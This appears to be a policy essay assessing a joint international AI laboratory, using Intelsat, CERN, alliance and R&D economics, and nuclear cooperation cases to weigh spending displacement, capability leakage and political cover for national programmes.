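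Nobody had defined significant harm. In a 1985 order excerpted in JAXA's *Space Law*, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that "significant" was simply a compromise between "substantial" and "any". Intelsat decided case by case, largely by estimating how much traffic it would lose. In its first dozen years it considered six separate systems, including European, Arab and South-East Asian ones, and found all of them harmless. It expected to lose little or no traffic to the European and Arab systems.

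The clause was first seriously tested when American companies applied to run satellites across the Atlantic, on Intelsat's own routes. In November 1984, President Reagan decided that such systems were in the national interest. Two months later, Intelsat adopted a resolution urging members not to take part in them. According to Katkin, all 109 members except the United States supported it. The FCC authorised the systems anyway in July 1985, and Intelsat did not use Article XIV(d) to try to block them. An Ariane rocket launched the first private American satellite for international service, owned by PanAmSat, in June 1988, according to Arianespace's *A boost for civil and military communications* (2005).

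Although nobody could enforce the clause, it helped to hold back the most powerful member's companies for about a decade, but didn't keep them out. To avoid significant harm, the FCC barred the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main source of income. The government relaxed this restriction only in 1991, when it ordered full competition by 1997 (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

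Intelsat struggled once competition arrived. It had to serve every country on equal terms, and its director general complained to Congress in 1998 that decisions required negotiation among 143 members. Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of its traffic. By 1999, according to Katkin, it owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in high orbit. Congress ordered its privatisation in 2000, and investors bought its fleet in 2005 for $5 billion.

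A joint AI laboratory could have a similar clause, requiring members to consult it before training a model that might rival its own. Six months' notice would be valuable in an AI race because the other members would know about the model before training began. But a government could avoid giving notice by calling the model a national security project, as governments could with satellites under Intelsat's treaty. The member with the strongest companies would also have the most to gain from ignoring the clause.

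### Smaller prizes and slower copies

None of these programmes offered a prize like the one governments expect from advanced AI. A country that loses the race back to the Moon loses prestige but keeps its satellites, rockets and army, and a company that loses a launch contract can bid for the next one.

The size of the prize affects whether an extra competitor does harm. In the version of Gan's formula where each lab's hazard is fixed, a third equal lab makes the other two race harder only if the prize is worth more than a lab's ordinary business. If the prize is worth a tenth of that business, adding the third lab lowers the hurdle slightly, from 1.29% to 1.23%. If it is worth three times that business, as Gan assumes for AI, the hurdle rises. The formula can only illustrate the point because space agencies are not commercial AI labs, but a new frontier lab might be dangerous even though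 Europe could add Ariane to the launch market without much danger.

The harm from accidents in space also falls mostly on the agency that caused them. In 1967, during the first race to the Moon, a fire killed three American astronauts on the ground and a Soviet cosmonaut died when his spacecraft crashed. Both countries then stopped crewed flights for more than a year to fix their spacecraft. An AI developer that neglected safety in its haste could harm people everywhere, so it would bear a smaller share of the harm it caused.

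Hardware is also much harder to copy than model weights. When the United States let Russia send India some engines but not the means to make more, India had to spend years learning to build its own. A joint laboratory that gave its members access to a model but not its weights would make a similar distinction. Anyone who obtained the weights, by agreement or by theft, would have the model at once, without the decades of work that Tiangong took. But because weights can be copied, a laboratory can also give every member the whole model, whereas the partners in a space station have to bargain over every seat.

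## Pooled talent and money, tested on CERN

Supporters of a joint AI laboratory expect it to absorb engineers and money that would otherwise go into the race. Critics expect governments to pay for it on top of their current spending, so national labs would lose nothing and total research would increase.

Suppose a government spends 100 a year on its national lab and agrees to pay 30 to a joint laboratory. If it takes the 30 from the national lab, that lab keeps 70 and total spending stays at 100. If it raises new money, the national lab keeps its 100 and the total rises to 130. The outcome is more likely to fall in between. If the national lab loses 12, for example, 40% of the contribution has displaced national spending and the rest is new money.

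Even if all the joint lab's talent and money would otherwise have gone to the national lab, losing them might slow the national lab without making it race less hard, because it could still divide its remaining resources in the same way.

### Allies who spend less when others spend

Economists have studied displacement in military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats defence as a good that allies share, since an army that deters an attack on one ally often protects the others too. When one ally spends more, the others get some defence free and have less reason to buy their own.

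Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 4. Once they are allies, Little Atlantis benefits from all 10 units, more than it was willing to pay for, so it buys none. The alliance ends up with 10 units instead of 14. The effect is weaker if Little Atlantis spends some of the money it saves on extra defence.

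NATO's figures for 1964 fit this pattern moderately well. The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%, and across 14 members the rank correlation between national income and the share spent on defence was 0.49. But Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7%, the second-highest share. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser use as an example of military spending for a purely national purpose. An ally's army can't replace that kind of spending. Sandler's *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993) surveys later work on military spending that brings both shared and national benefits.

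Olson and Zeckhauser also make an exception for times of all-out war or great insecurity, when a country may put everything it can into defence, whatever its allies do. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew.

If the theory is right, a government will cut back its national lab when the joint laboratory's models do the same job. This might work for medical research or for defences against a danger all the members face. It is less likely for military AI, or where the government wants jobs and tax revenue from a domestic industry. A government that thinks its survival depends on AI may not cut back at all.

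The theory also assumes that the members are allies, but a rival's progress gives a state a reason to spend more. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies who distrust each other keep larger forces, partly in case they have to fight each other. A joint laboratory would therefore displace less national spending among rivals, whose racing matters most, than among friends.

### When cooperation leads to more research

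*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) shows that companies may do more research when they agree to cooperate on it, even though they no longer duplicate each other's work.

In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. Research lowers a firm's own costs by x and its rival's costs by βx. The number β is the spillover, the fraction of the benefit that the rival gets free. If each firm chooses its research alone, it chooses

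x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the two choose together, to maximise their combined profits, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Here a − A is the highest price any customer would pay minus the cost of production before any research. The number b measures how quickly the price falls as the firms produce more, and γ measures how expensive research is. The results below are for a − A = 100 and bγ = 2.

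| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen together | Effect of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | Down 40% |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | None |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | Up 78% |

When the spillover is small, a firm's research mainly takes customers from its rival, so two firms that cooperate to raise their combined profit do less of it. When the spillover is above one-half, the rival gains more from its own lower costs than it loses by facing a stronger competitor. A firm acting alone ignores that gain and does too little research, so firms that cooperate do more.

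In the column for separate decisions, each firm does less research as sharing increases, which agrees with Gan's result on published findings. But if the firms also plan their research together, they do more as sharing increases. A joint laboratory could therefore remove the slowdown from sharing if its members used it to agree on larger research budgets. However, the model leaves out danger, and two governments that feared a catastrophe could use the laboratory to agree on less capability research.

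d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's firms don't found a separate laboratory. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* is closer to a coexistence design, because its firms do joint research and their own research at the same time. The two kinds reinforce each other, since what a firm learns from its partners also makes its private research more productive. With two competing firms, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and the share rises with spillovers. If national labs are similar, engineers returning from the joint laboratory would give their governments a reason to spend more at home.

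### Why European governments founded CERN

CERN is an obvious test of these theories because its members had their own particle accelerators when they founded it and later built more. An accelerator drives particles to very high speeds and smashes them into a target or into each other. Physicists measure the energy it reaches in GeV (billions of electronvolts), and higher energies let them study smaller and heavier particles.

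CERN grew out of a UNESCO conference in Florence in June 1950, where the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that European countries pool people and money to buy equipment none could afford alone. According to the historian John Krige in Physics Today (2004), the founders also wanted to restore European physics, continue Europe's political integration and reverse the loss of its best scientists to the United States. Twelve countries signed the convention in 1953, and Quigg records that all their governments had approved it by 29 September 1954.

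Rabi's model was Brookhaven, an American laboratory that nine universities shared. Brookhaven had an accelerator and a nuclear reactor, but Rabi insisted that the European laboratory have no reactor. Reactors were too close to atomic power and weapons, and he thought governments would put national interests first and refuse to pool anything. CERN's founders thus made cooperation possible partly by leaving out the technology their countries were most likely to compete over.

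The American government had its own reasons to help. It wanted West Germany tied into a peaceful Europe, and American industry and weapons designers could use discoveries that Europeans published. The United States had just decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists to do war work, so it suited the American government to have Europeans do more of the basic research.

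### What the members did with their own accelerators

Joining CERN did not at first lead Britain to cut back at home. Harwell, the government's atomic research centre, and four universities already had accelerators by 1954. McCubbin (2022) reports in *Godfrey Stafford* that Sir George Thomson, a Nobel laureate, wondered aloud whether it was time to stop engineering and start doing some physics.

Instead, Britain founded the Rutherford Laboratory in 1957 to build a larger accelerator, Nimrod. Nimrod reached 8 GeV in 1963, four years after CERN had started a 28 GeV machine of the same general type. By then, the government had also approved NINA, an electron accelerator at Daresbury in the north of England, which began operating in 1966. Nimrod was never the most powerful machine, but by 1967 physicists had finished, started or prepared more than 30 experiments there.

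CERN did attract three of Harwell's leading accelerator experts. John Adams, Frank Goward and Mervyn Hine moved to Geneva soon after 1952, and Adams led the construction of CERN's 28 GeV machine. Godfrey Stafford, who later directed the Rutherford Laboratory, could also have gone, but took a post at Harwell because he could start experiments sooner there.

Other members kept national programmes too. West Germany founded the DESY laboratory in Hamburg in 1959, France ran a proton accelerator at Saclay, and Italy built an electron accelerator and later a collider at Frascati. Some of this was a division of labour, since DESY, Frascati and NINA accelerated electrons while CERN's large machines used protons. A national AI lab might likewise specialise in something the joint laboratory didn't do, but if that were military AI, the arrangement would do little to ease fears.

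Britain's programme began to shrink only when CERN planned a much larger machine, originally of 300 GeV. Some of the pressure to build it came from competition. In a British parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1968), an MP asked where Europe would stand if it stopped while the United States and the Soviet Union carried on.

The British research council offered to cut about £6 million from its annual domestic budget of about £18 million to help pay for the machine. According to McCubbin, the cut would have closed at least one of the two national accelerators and probably both. The government refused to join anyway. In its statement (Hansard, 1968), it mentioned the recent devaluation of the pound and the balance between particle physics and other sciences, and promised to continue developing the national facilities.

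Adams then found a cheaper plan that put the new machine next to CERN's existing site, and Britain changed its mind. In December 1970, Margaret Thatcher, then the education and science secretary, told Parliament that joining would need no "additional public expenditure" (Hansard (1970)). Two weeks later she said that the research council spent about £20 million a year on particle physics, including Britain's CERN subscription, and that the savings would come mainly from Rutherford and Daresbury (Hansard (1970)).

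In this case, displacement was almost complete. Europhysics News' *Research with CERN 400 GeV Accelerator* (1976) reports that research had begun on the new machine, which by then had reached 400 GeV. NINA closed in 1977 and Nimrod in 1978. The education secretary, Shirley Williams, explained in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, *Science Research Council*) that international facilities were available instead and that the closures would free money for other research, particularly engineering.

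The closures came more than 20 years after Britain joined CERN. They were possible because one research council paid for both the national machines and the CERN subscription, and because CERN's new machine was about 50 times as powerful as Nimrod. British physicists still wanted a national machine, and by 1973 they were planning a new collider at Rutherford. They dropped it only after West Germany approved a similar one at DESY in 1975.

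The Rutherford Laboratory then turned to neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. The government had decided in 1972 to join a French and German research reactor instead of building its own, another clear case of displacement. But within a few years, Rutherford was converting Nimrod into a national neutron source of a different kind. A research laboratory with skilled staff and expensive buildings will look for new work, and an AI lab that gave up one kind of frontier research might do the same.

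When money is short, governments can also cut the joint programme. In the later 1980s, Stevenson reported in *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* that a funding crisis had brought Britain close to leaving. Britain stayed, but a joint AI laboratory that relied on yearly contributions would face the same risk whenever a member wanted more money for its own lab.

### The W and Z particles and the Super Collider

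CERN's best-known victory over American laboratories came in 1983, when its physicists announced the discovery of the W particle in January and the Z a few months later. These particles carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. To find them, the physicists had converted CERN's 400 GeV accelerator to collide protons with antiprotons.

Americans reacted partly with hurt pride. A *New York Times* editorial in June was headlined "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". In July, a panel of physicists advising the US Department of Energy recommended abandoning Isabelle, an unfinished collider at Brookhaven, and designing a far more powerful one. This became the Superconducting Super Collider, which President Reagan approved in 1987. Its tunnel, in Texas, was to be about 87 kilometres long.

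CERN probably influenced when the Americans made their bid and how they argued for it, more than whether they wanted a bigger machine. American physicists had discussed a giant collider at a meeting in 1982, before CERN discovered the W and Z particles, and Isabelle was already in trouble because its magnets had taken years to get right. But Isabelle was meant to look for those particles, so CERN's success removed one of the best reasons to finish it. The wish to regain the lead also helped Isabelle's successor win political support.

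Critics of a joint AI laboratory can fairly count this as a case of an outsider trying to leap ahead. But the Americans had encouraged CERN's founding and reacted this way only when CERN beat them. A catch-up laboratory might therefore cause little alarm for years and then a great deal once it produced the best model.

Congress cancelled the Super Collider in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion. The estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to around $11 billion, the Cold War was over and Congress wanted to cut the deficit. Krige writes that many particle physicists then saw their future in a world laboratory modelled on CERN. The United States later helped pay for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A rival could join so late because CERN had no commercial or military advantage to protect. The Soviet Union and its allies had run their own joint institute at Dubna since 1956.

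### How the AI budgets compare

The European proposal has the most detailed budget for a joint AI laboratory. Juijn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years. It would spend €13 billion on 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, €5 billion on connecting them and €6.5 billion on buildings, cooling and other equipment. Staff would cost €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. They found that other proposals ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion.

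Company spending has grown greatly since then. Juijn and colleagues put Microsoft's spending on data centres at $19 billion a quarter. By January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations was comparing its laboratory with Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion that year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

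The table converts euros at $1.15 and assumes that the most expensive proposal would also last three years.

| Budget | Average per year | Share of the four companies' 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|
| European laboratory, buildings and equipment only | $9 billion | 1.3% |
| European laboratory, everything | $12 billion | 1.7% |
| Most expensive proposal | $42 billion | 5.8% |
| Microsoft's plan for 2025 | $80 billion | 11% |
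| Average of the four companies, 2026 | $181 billion | 25% |

The four companies together would spend the equivalent of the European laboratory's three-year budget for buildings and equipment in about two weeks. The laboratory would need about four-fifths of the European Union's annual budget to spend as much as the average company of the four.

These comparisons exaggerate the laboratory's weakness, because the companies' spending also pays for cloud services and for running finished models for customers. If only a tenth of it went to developing new frontier models, that would be $73 billion, about eight times the laboratory's $9 billion. The Centre also cites DeepSeek, which had just done well with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer doesn't always win. But a more efficient method also helps richer developers once they learn it, and they have more chips to use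 it on.

### Whether a joint laboratory would take money from the race

NINA closed because its funders were also paying for CERN. The leading national AI labs get their money from investors and customers, so a government's contribution to a joint laboratory wouldn't reduce their funding. Thatcher funded CERN from within the civil science budget. A government that did the same for AI would probably take the money from university research or public supercomputers, which contribute little to the race.

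Displacement would be more likely if the state ran its own frontier programme or if the companies paid into the joint laboratory. A company might contribute if it expected to use the results, but the theory of joint and private research suggests that this expectation could also encourage it to do more research of its own.

A joint laboratory could still take chips from national labs. If Nvidia's output were fixed, 200,000 superchips for the laboratory would leave 200,000 fewer for everyone else. In 2024, however, Google alone had ordered at least 400,000. A large new order would raise prices and perhaps lengthen waiting times, but it would also give chip makers a reason to expand production. National labs would notice the loss most in the first year or two, before new factories opened. Slowing them by buying up chips would cost far more than any of these proposals allow.

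### Whether it would take people

Researchers may be harder to replace than money. Juijn and colleagues budget €1.5 billion a year for 3,000 staff, an average of €500,000 each. That average is generous for a public body, but Google DeepMind was already offering some leading researchers millions of dollars in shares. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

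If the laboratory paid 100 leading researchers €10 million a year each, it would spend €1 billion and have an average of about €172,000 left for each of the other 2,900 employees. Ten signing bonuses of $100 million would use more than half of a year's staff budget. The laboratory would therefore have to attract many of its best people with interesting work, a public mission or a chance to live near home.

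Juijn and colleagues expect large amounts of compute to attract researchers as well, since academics have often moved to companies to test their ideas on a larger scale. But researchers at leading companies already have plenty of compute, so the people most likely to come are academics. They would increase the number of people working on frontier models unless the laboratory gave them other work.

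A European laboratory could also keep some researchers from leaving, as CERN's founders hoped CERN would. According to Juijn and colleagues, 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe go on to work there, and more than 13% leave for the United States. Some of the researchers who stayed because of the laboratory would otherwise have helped American companies race.

Suppose the national labs employ 10,000 researchers between them and lose 1,000 to the joint laboratory. Their workforce falls by a tenth until they hire replacements. If the 1,000 continue the same capability research, the total effort stays the same and the national labs gain a competitor. If they move to safety research, capability effort falls by a tenth, at least for a while. The benefit of pooling talent therefore depends mostly on what work the joint laboratory gives people.

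CERN could attract physicists without matching company salaries because it had machines that physicists couldn't use anywhere else, whereas AI researchers can already do frontier work at several companies. CERN also didn't need to take physicists away from their universities. British physicists prepared experiments at home and travelled to Geneva to run them, and Thatcher expected little change in the employment of scientists.

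### Open results and no weapons

Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available (CERN's *Where did it all begin?*). Both rules made it easier for members to give up national machines. British physicists could read CERN's results whether or not Nimrod was running, and closing NINA didn't weaken Britain's defences.

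A joint AI laboratory would find it hard to follow either rule. If it published its model weights, outsiders could use them without contributing, including criminals and hostile states. If it kept them secret, members would worry about who had access and whether they would get the latest version. In either case, a government with a national lab could use that lab's models instead.

A ban on military work would be hard to enforce because the same model can do both civilian and military work. Rabi could exclude the reactor and keep the accelerator because they were separate machines. A model that finds software faults well can help a hospital protect its records or help an army attack a power grid. Members could forbid the laboratory to help with such attacks, but any member that received the model's weights could use them that way itself.

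## Capability and cover for members' national programmes

A joint laboratory could leak capabilities to a member's national programme. It could also provide cover by serving as an excuse for that programme. Critics often make both complaints at once, but either problem can occur without the other.

A joint laboratory could make a member's national programme more capable without giving it an excuse to avoid inspection, or provide the excuse alone. If country A's engineers come home with a better way to train models, and country B knows it, A's national lab has gained only capability. Even if the laboratory produces nothing useful, A's government could use its membership as an excuse every time B asks to inspect A's data centres.

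Leakage and cover also need different remedies. Strict security inside the joint laboratory would limit leakage but wouldn't affect what A tells B. Cover would be less useful if A's national lab were inspected, but engineers would still remember what they learned at the joint laboratory.

### What could leave the laboratory

| What could pass | How it could reach a national lab | What could hold it back | Does it leave with staff? |
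|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft, or a transfer that the members agreed | Secure hardware and limits on outgoing data | Only if someone carries out a copy |
| Training methods | Conversation, notes and memory | Dividing the work so that few people know all of it | Yes |
| Trained people | They go home, or their government recalls them | Good pay and long contracts | Yes |
| Data | Copying, or collecting the model's answers to many questions | Access controls and limits on queries | Mostly not |
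| Access to compute | A member runs national work on the shared machines | Logs, and approval for large jobs | No |

Security measures work best on weights, because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If a thief could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without being noticed, stealing the model would take 200 days. Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut that to 50 days, still leaving some time to catch the thief. But a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop an insider who can reach the disks, and it doesn't help if the laboratory gives the weights to every member.

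Weights could also leak from a laboratory that trained no frontier models of its own. A safety laboratory would need models from the national labs, and Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that researchers worry the laboratory might have to copy them to design good tests. The copies could spread before anyone had tested the models adequately. Research into how models work internally may carry less risk because it may not need the latest models.

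Training methods are much harder to contain. An engineer can remember that one approach works, or that another failed after months of expensive trials, and either fact could save a national lab a lot of compute. Compartmentalising some findings, as Brundage suggests, would help, but researchers who know less about a project can contribute less to it.

Many of the staff would probably be on loan from member states, which would expect them back. A contract could forbid them to use what they had learned, but the laboratory could hardly enforce it if their government wanted them to break it. A waiting period before they joined a frontier team at home might be more realistic. AI methods go out of date quickly, so even a year's delay would make their knowledge less useful.

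Shared compute is the easiest of these to take back, since the chips stay where they are and the laboratory can close a member's account.

### When leaks between rivals help

Goldstein and Salib consider leaks between American and Chinese researchers an advantage of their plan. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the leaks continue. If one side's methods leak only once, the other catches up, but whoever makes the next advance can keep it secret. The race is then closer, and first place is worth as much as before. If each side keeps learning what the other discovers, neither can stay ahead for long, and first place is worth less.

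The safety formula from Armstrong and colleagues, μ/(en) for n teams, can illustrate the difference. A leak that makes the teams more alike lowers μ, the range of their capabilities, so a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins. A continuing leak should also lower e, the enmity between teams, because a team loses less when its rival wins.

| What leaks | μ | e | Teams | Probability of disaster |
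|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% |
| One set of methods, once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| Methods, continually | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0% |
| Methods, continually, and a third team gets them | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 33% |

In this example, a leak that halves the differences between teams is harmless only if it also halves what each team loses by coming second. The values are invented, and real developers know more about their own strength than the teams in this version of the model do. Still, the example shows how both sides can be right about leakage. Supporters usually imagine a steady exchange that makes a lead pointless, while critics fear that someone will get just enough help to join the race.

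The exchange also has to run in both directions. If A's researchers supplied most of the ideas, B might be calmer, but A would be tempted to send weaker researchers to the joint laboratory or to hurry at home to rebuild its lead.

Goldstein and Salib's argument covers leaks between the two countries, and it is weaker when findings reach a third state or company that can use them. Most recipients could not use them, because they lack the compute to train a frontier model. Someone who stole a finished model's weights could run and adapt it but might not be able to build the next one. Stolen weights could therefore give many people a dangerous model without adding many competitors. Leaked methods are more likely to add a competitor if they reach a country that already has plenty of chips. This distinction will matter less if models become good enough at AI research to help whoever obtains them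 design better ones.

### Dubna, Urenco and India's reactor

Nuclear cooperation is a useful test because civilian and military programmes draw on much of the same knowledge, and because the members of a joint nuclear laboratory continued their national programmes.

The Soviet Union, China and nine other communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. China sent many physicists. Wang Ganchang became a vice-director and led a team there that discovered a new particle. He returned to China at the end of 1960 and soon joined its nuclear weapons programme. Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist at Dubna, also returned and joined the programme. China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964.

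The institute did basic research and did not teach its visitors to build weapons. China gained experienced people, and laboratory security could not have kept them in Dubna. But Chinese leaders had decided to build a bomb in January 1955, more than a year before the institute existed. China also had much more direct help. In 1957 the Soviet government promised technical assistance with the weapon itself, then stopped providing it in 1959 and withdrew its advisers in 1960. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oil for nukes* describes Soviet aid to China's weapons programme as inadvertent. That may be fair of Dubna, but the 1957 promise was deliberate. Dubna probably sped up China's programme somewhat, but China would very likely have had a programme without it.

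Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that reactors use, and a state that enriches uranium much further can make material for a bomb. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later, the firm had him translate German documents on advanced enrichment machines, and he spent more than two weeks at the plant where Urenco was developing them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and then led Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

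Pakistan was not a member of Urenco, so the leak went to an outsider. The partners guarded their plant better than their subcontractors, and a joint AI laboratory would also have many subcontractors, for cooling, software, chip maintenance and translation. As with China, Pakistan's government wanted a bomb before the leak, having started its weapons programme in January 1972. Khan's access affected how it got one. By contrast, West Germany and the Netherlands, both Urenco members, built no nuclear weapons, although they had the technology and the engineers. Britain, the third member, already had nuclear weapons.

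India's case is the best-known example of cover. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. The reactor began operating in 1960, and Indian scientists used it both for genuine research and to produce the plutonium for the nuclear explosive that India tested in May 1974. India called the explosion peaceful, and so claimed to have kept its promise.

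Canada supplied the reactor, without which India would have needed another source of plutonium, and did so only because the project was labelled peaceful. The label also gave India an excuse, because the two governments had never agreed whether an explosion could count as peaceful. This vague wording mattered as much as the lack of inspectors. The charter of a joint AI laboratory could have the same weakness if it allowed members to use models for "defensive" or "civilian" purposes and left each member to decide what that meant.

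Other governments tightened the rules after India's test. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, the test led to American efforts to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. The test also contributed to a 1978 American law that set much stricter terms for new cooperation agreements.

### Civilian help and nuclear weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tests whether civilian nuclear cooperation spreads weapons, using more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. Single cases can't settle the question, because people remember the ones where cooperation went wrong. Across the agreements, states that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists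 or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to the article in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. Matthew Kroenig's own research links the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance and which consists of bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If the danger comes mainly from this kind of help, a joint AI laboratory might train people fairly safely as long as it didn't share its weights and its best training methods, but if Fuhrmann is right, training people is also a risk.

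Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, note that this research overlooked the most widely available source of help, the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is the United Nations body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. As a shared institution with many members, it resembles a joint laboratory more closely than a two-government agreement does. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving its help with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

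Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different conclusion by studying states that were building or running nuclear power stations. Of these, 28 never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seventeen states pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, but only five of them had begun a power programme first. Only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

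| Outcome | States without nuclear power | States with nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only reactors in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

Wealth and industry explain much of the association in the second row, because rich industrial countries are more likely to build power stations and more able to build bombs. After adjusting for this, Miller estimates that a nuclear power programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 40%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by more than seven.

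There are so few weapons programmes that one country can change the results. Before the adjustment, a power programme multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Leaving out Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, reduces that to about 2.1. With so few cases, the figures also can't rule out a moderate effect.

Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than it seems, because Fuhrmann studied nuclear cooperation agreements and Miller studied nuclear power programmes. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller also excludes research reactors, the kind that India used. He thinks it is almost a tautology that nuclear knowledge in general helps states build nuclear weapons. A joint AI laboratory would mostly provide research experience and training, so it is more like the help Fuhrmann studied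 than like a power station. Miller's reassuring results therefore apply to it less directly.

Hymans (2011) argues that civilian cooperation can even hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons. This could happen if its best scientists made contacts abroad and then emigrated. China's physicists went home from Dubna, but a state that sent its few leading AI researchers to a well-paid joint laboratory might not get them back.

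### States that wanted weapons anyway

Fuhrmann's result could be misleading if states that already want weapons seek civilian help, because those states would be more likely to build bombs even if the help made no difference. An example with invented numbers shows how large this selection problem can be.

Suppose that 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and that a fifth of them start a weapons programme whether or not they get help. Fifteen of the 20 seek civilian cooperation, as do 30 of the other 80 states. Three of the 45 states that cooperate then start weapons programmes (6.7%), compared with one of the 55 that do not (1.8%). Cooperation appears to make a weapons programme almost four times as likely, although it has no effect in this example.

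Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate study of the same kind of agreements, Fuhrmann finds that states give nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to befriend their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A state that shares an enemy with its supplier already has a reason to want a bomb. When threatened states receive help and later seek weapons, the help may have led them to do so, or the supplier may have chosen states that were already inclined to.

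Miller compares each state's power programme in one year with its decision about weapons in the next, so that a weapons programme can't have caused a reactor that came before it. But a government may plan more than a year ahead. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all started building power reactors after they had begun to pursue weapons, which suggests that interest in weapons sometimes comes first.

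A joint AI laboratory would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because the governments most eager to join would often be those with the greatest ambitions in AI. If members' national labs later grew faster than other countries' labs, they might have grown just as fast had their countries not joined, though critics would blame leakage. Better evidence would come from comparing members that sent many researchers with similar members that sent few, or from seeing what happened to a national lab when the joint laboratory lost its funding for unrelated reasons.

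### Why cover attracts attention

The argument that membership would give cover to a national programme assumes that somebody would object to the programme, that membership would make the objection less effective, and that the programme would therefore go faster. In the nuclear case, according to Miller, a power programme lets a state buy sensitive technology while plausibly denying that it wants weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, helps by guaranteeing members a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

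Miller points out that cover would be expected to help a state finish a weapons programme, not to make it more likely to start one. The third row of his table, which compares success rates, is therefore the relevant test. Weapons programmes run alongside nuclear power succeeded in four of nine cases (44%) and the others in three of eight (38%), a small difference. But if North Korea is counted as having a nuclear power programme, the rates become 50% and about 29%.

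Cover may have helped so little because a public programme also draws attention. Foreign companies deliver equipment, intelligence agencies know which sites to watch, and inspectors visit. In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import enrichment or plutonium technology and justified the imports as part of a nuclear power programme. In each case, the United States at least partly stopped the exports or tightened the conditions on them.

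States that avoided attention sometimes got further. From the late 1950s, Israel secretly built a reactor with French help, although it had no nuclear power programme to explain it. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought much would depend on whether it could buy a large reactor. Iraq instead worked secretly on enriching uranium, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

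This comparison has a serious flaw for AI, because nuclear inspectors visit a country's own power stations, whereas people working at a joint AI laboratory would see only that laboratory. A member could improve its reputation by joining while nobody inspected its national lab. In 1978, the United States closed a similar gap in nuclear trade by refusing exports to countries that did not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those that other suppliers had built. The equivalent for AI would be to admit only states that opened all their large data centres to inspection, a condition many governments would reject.

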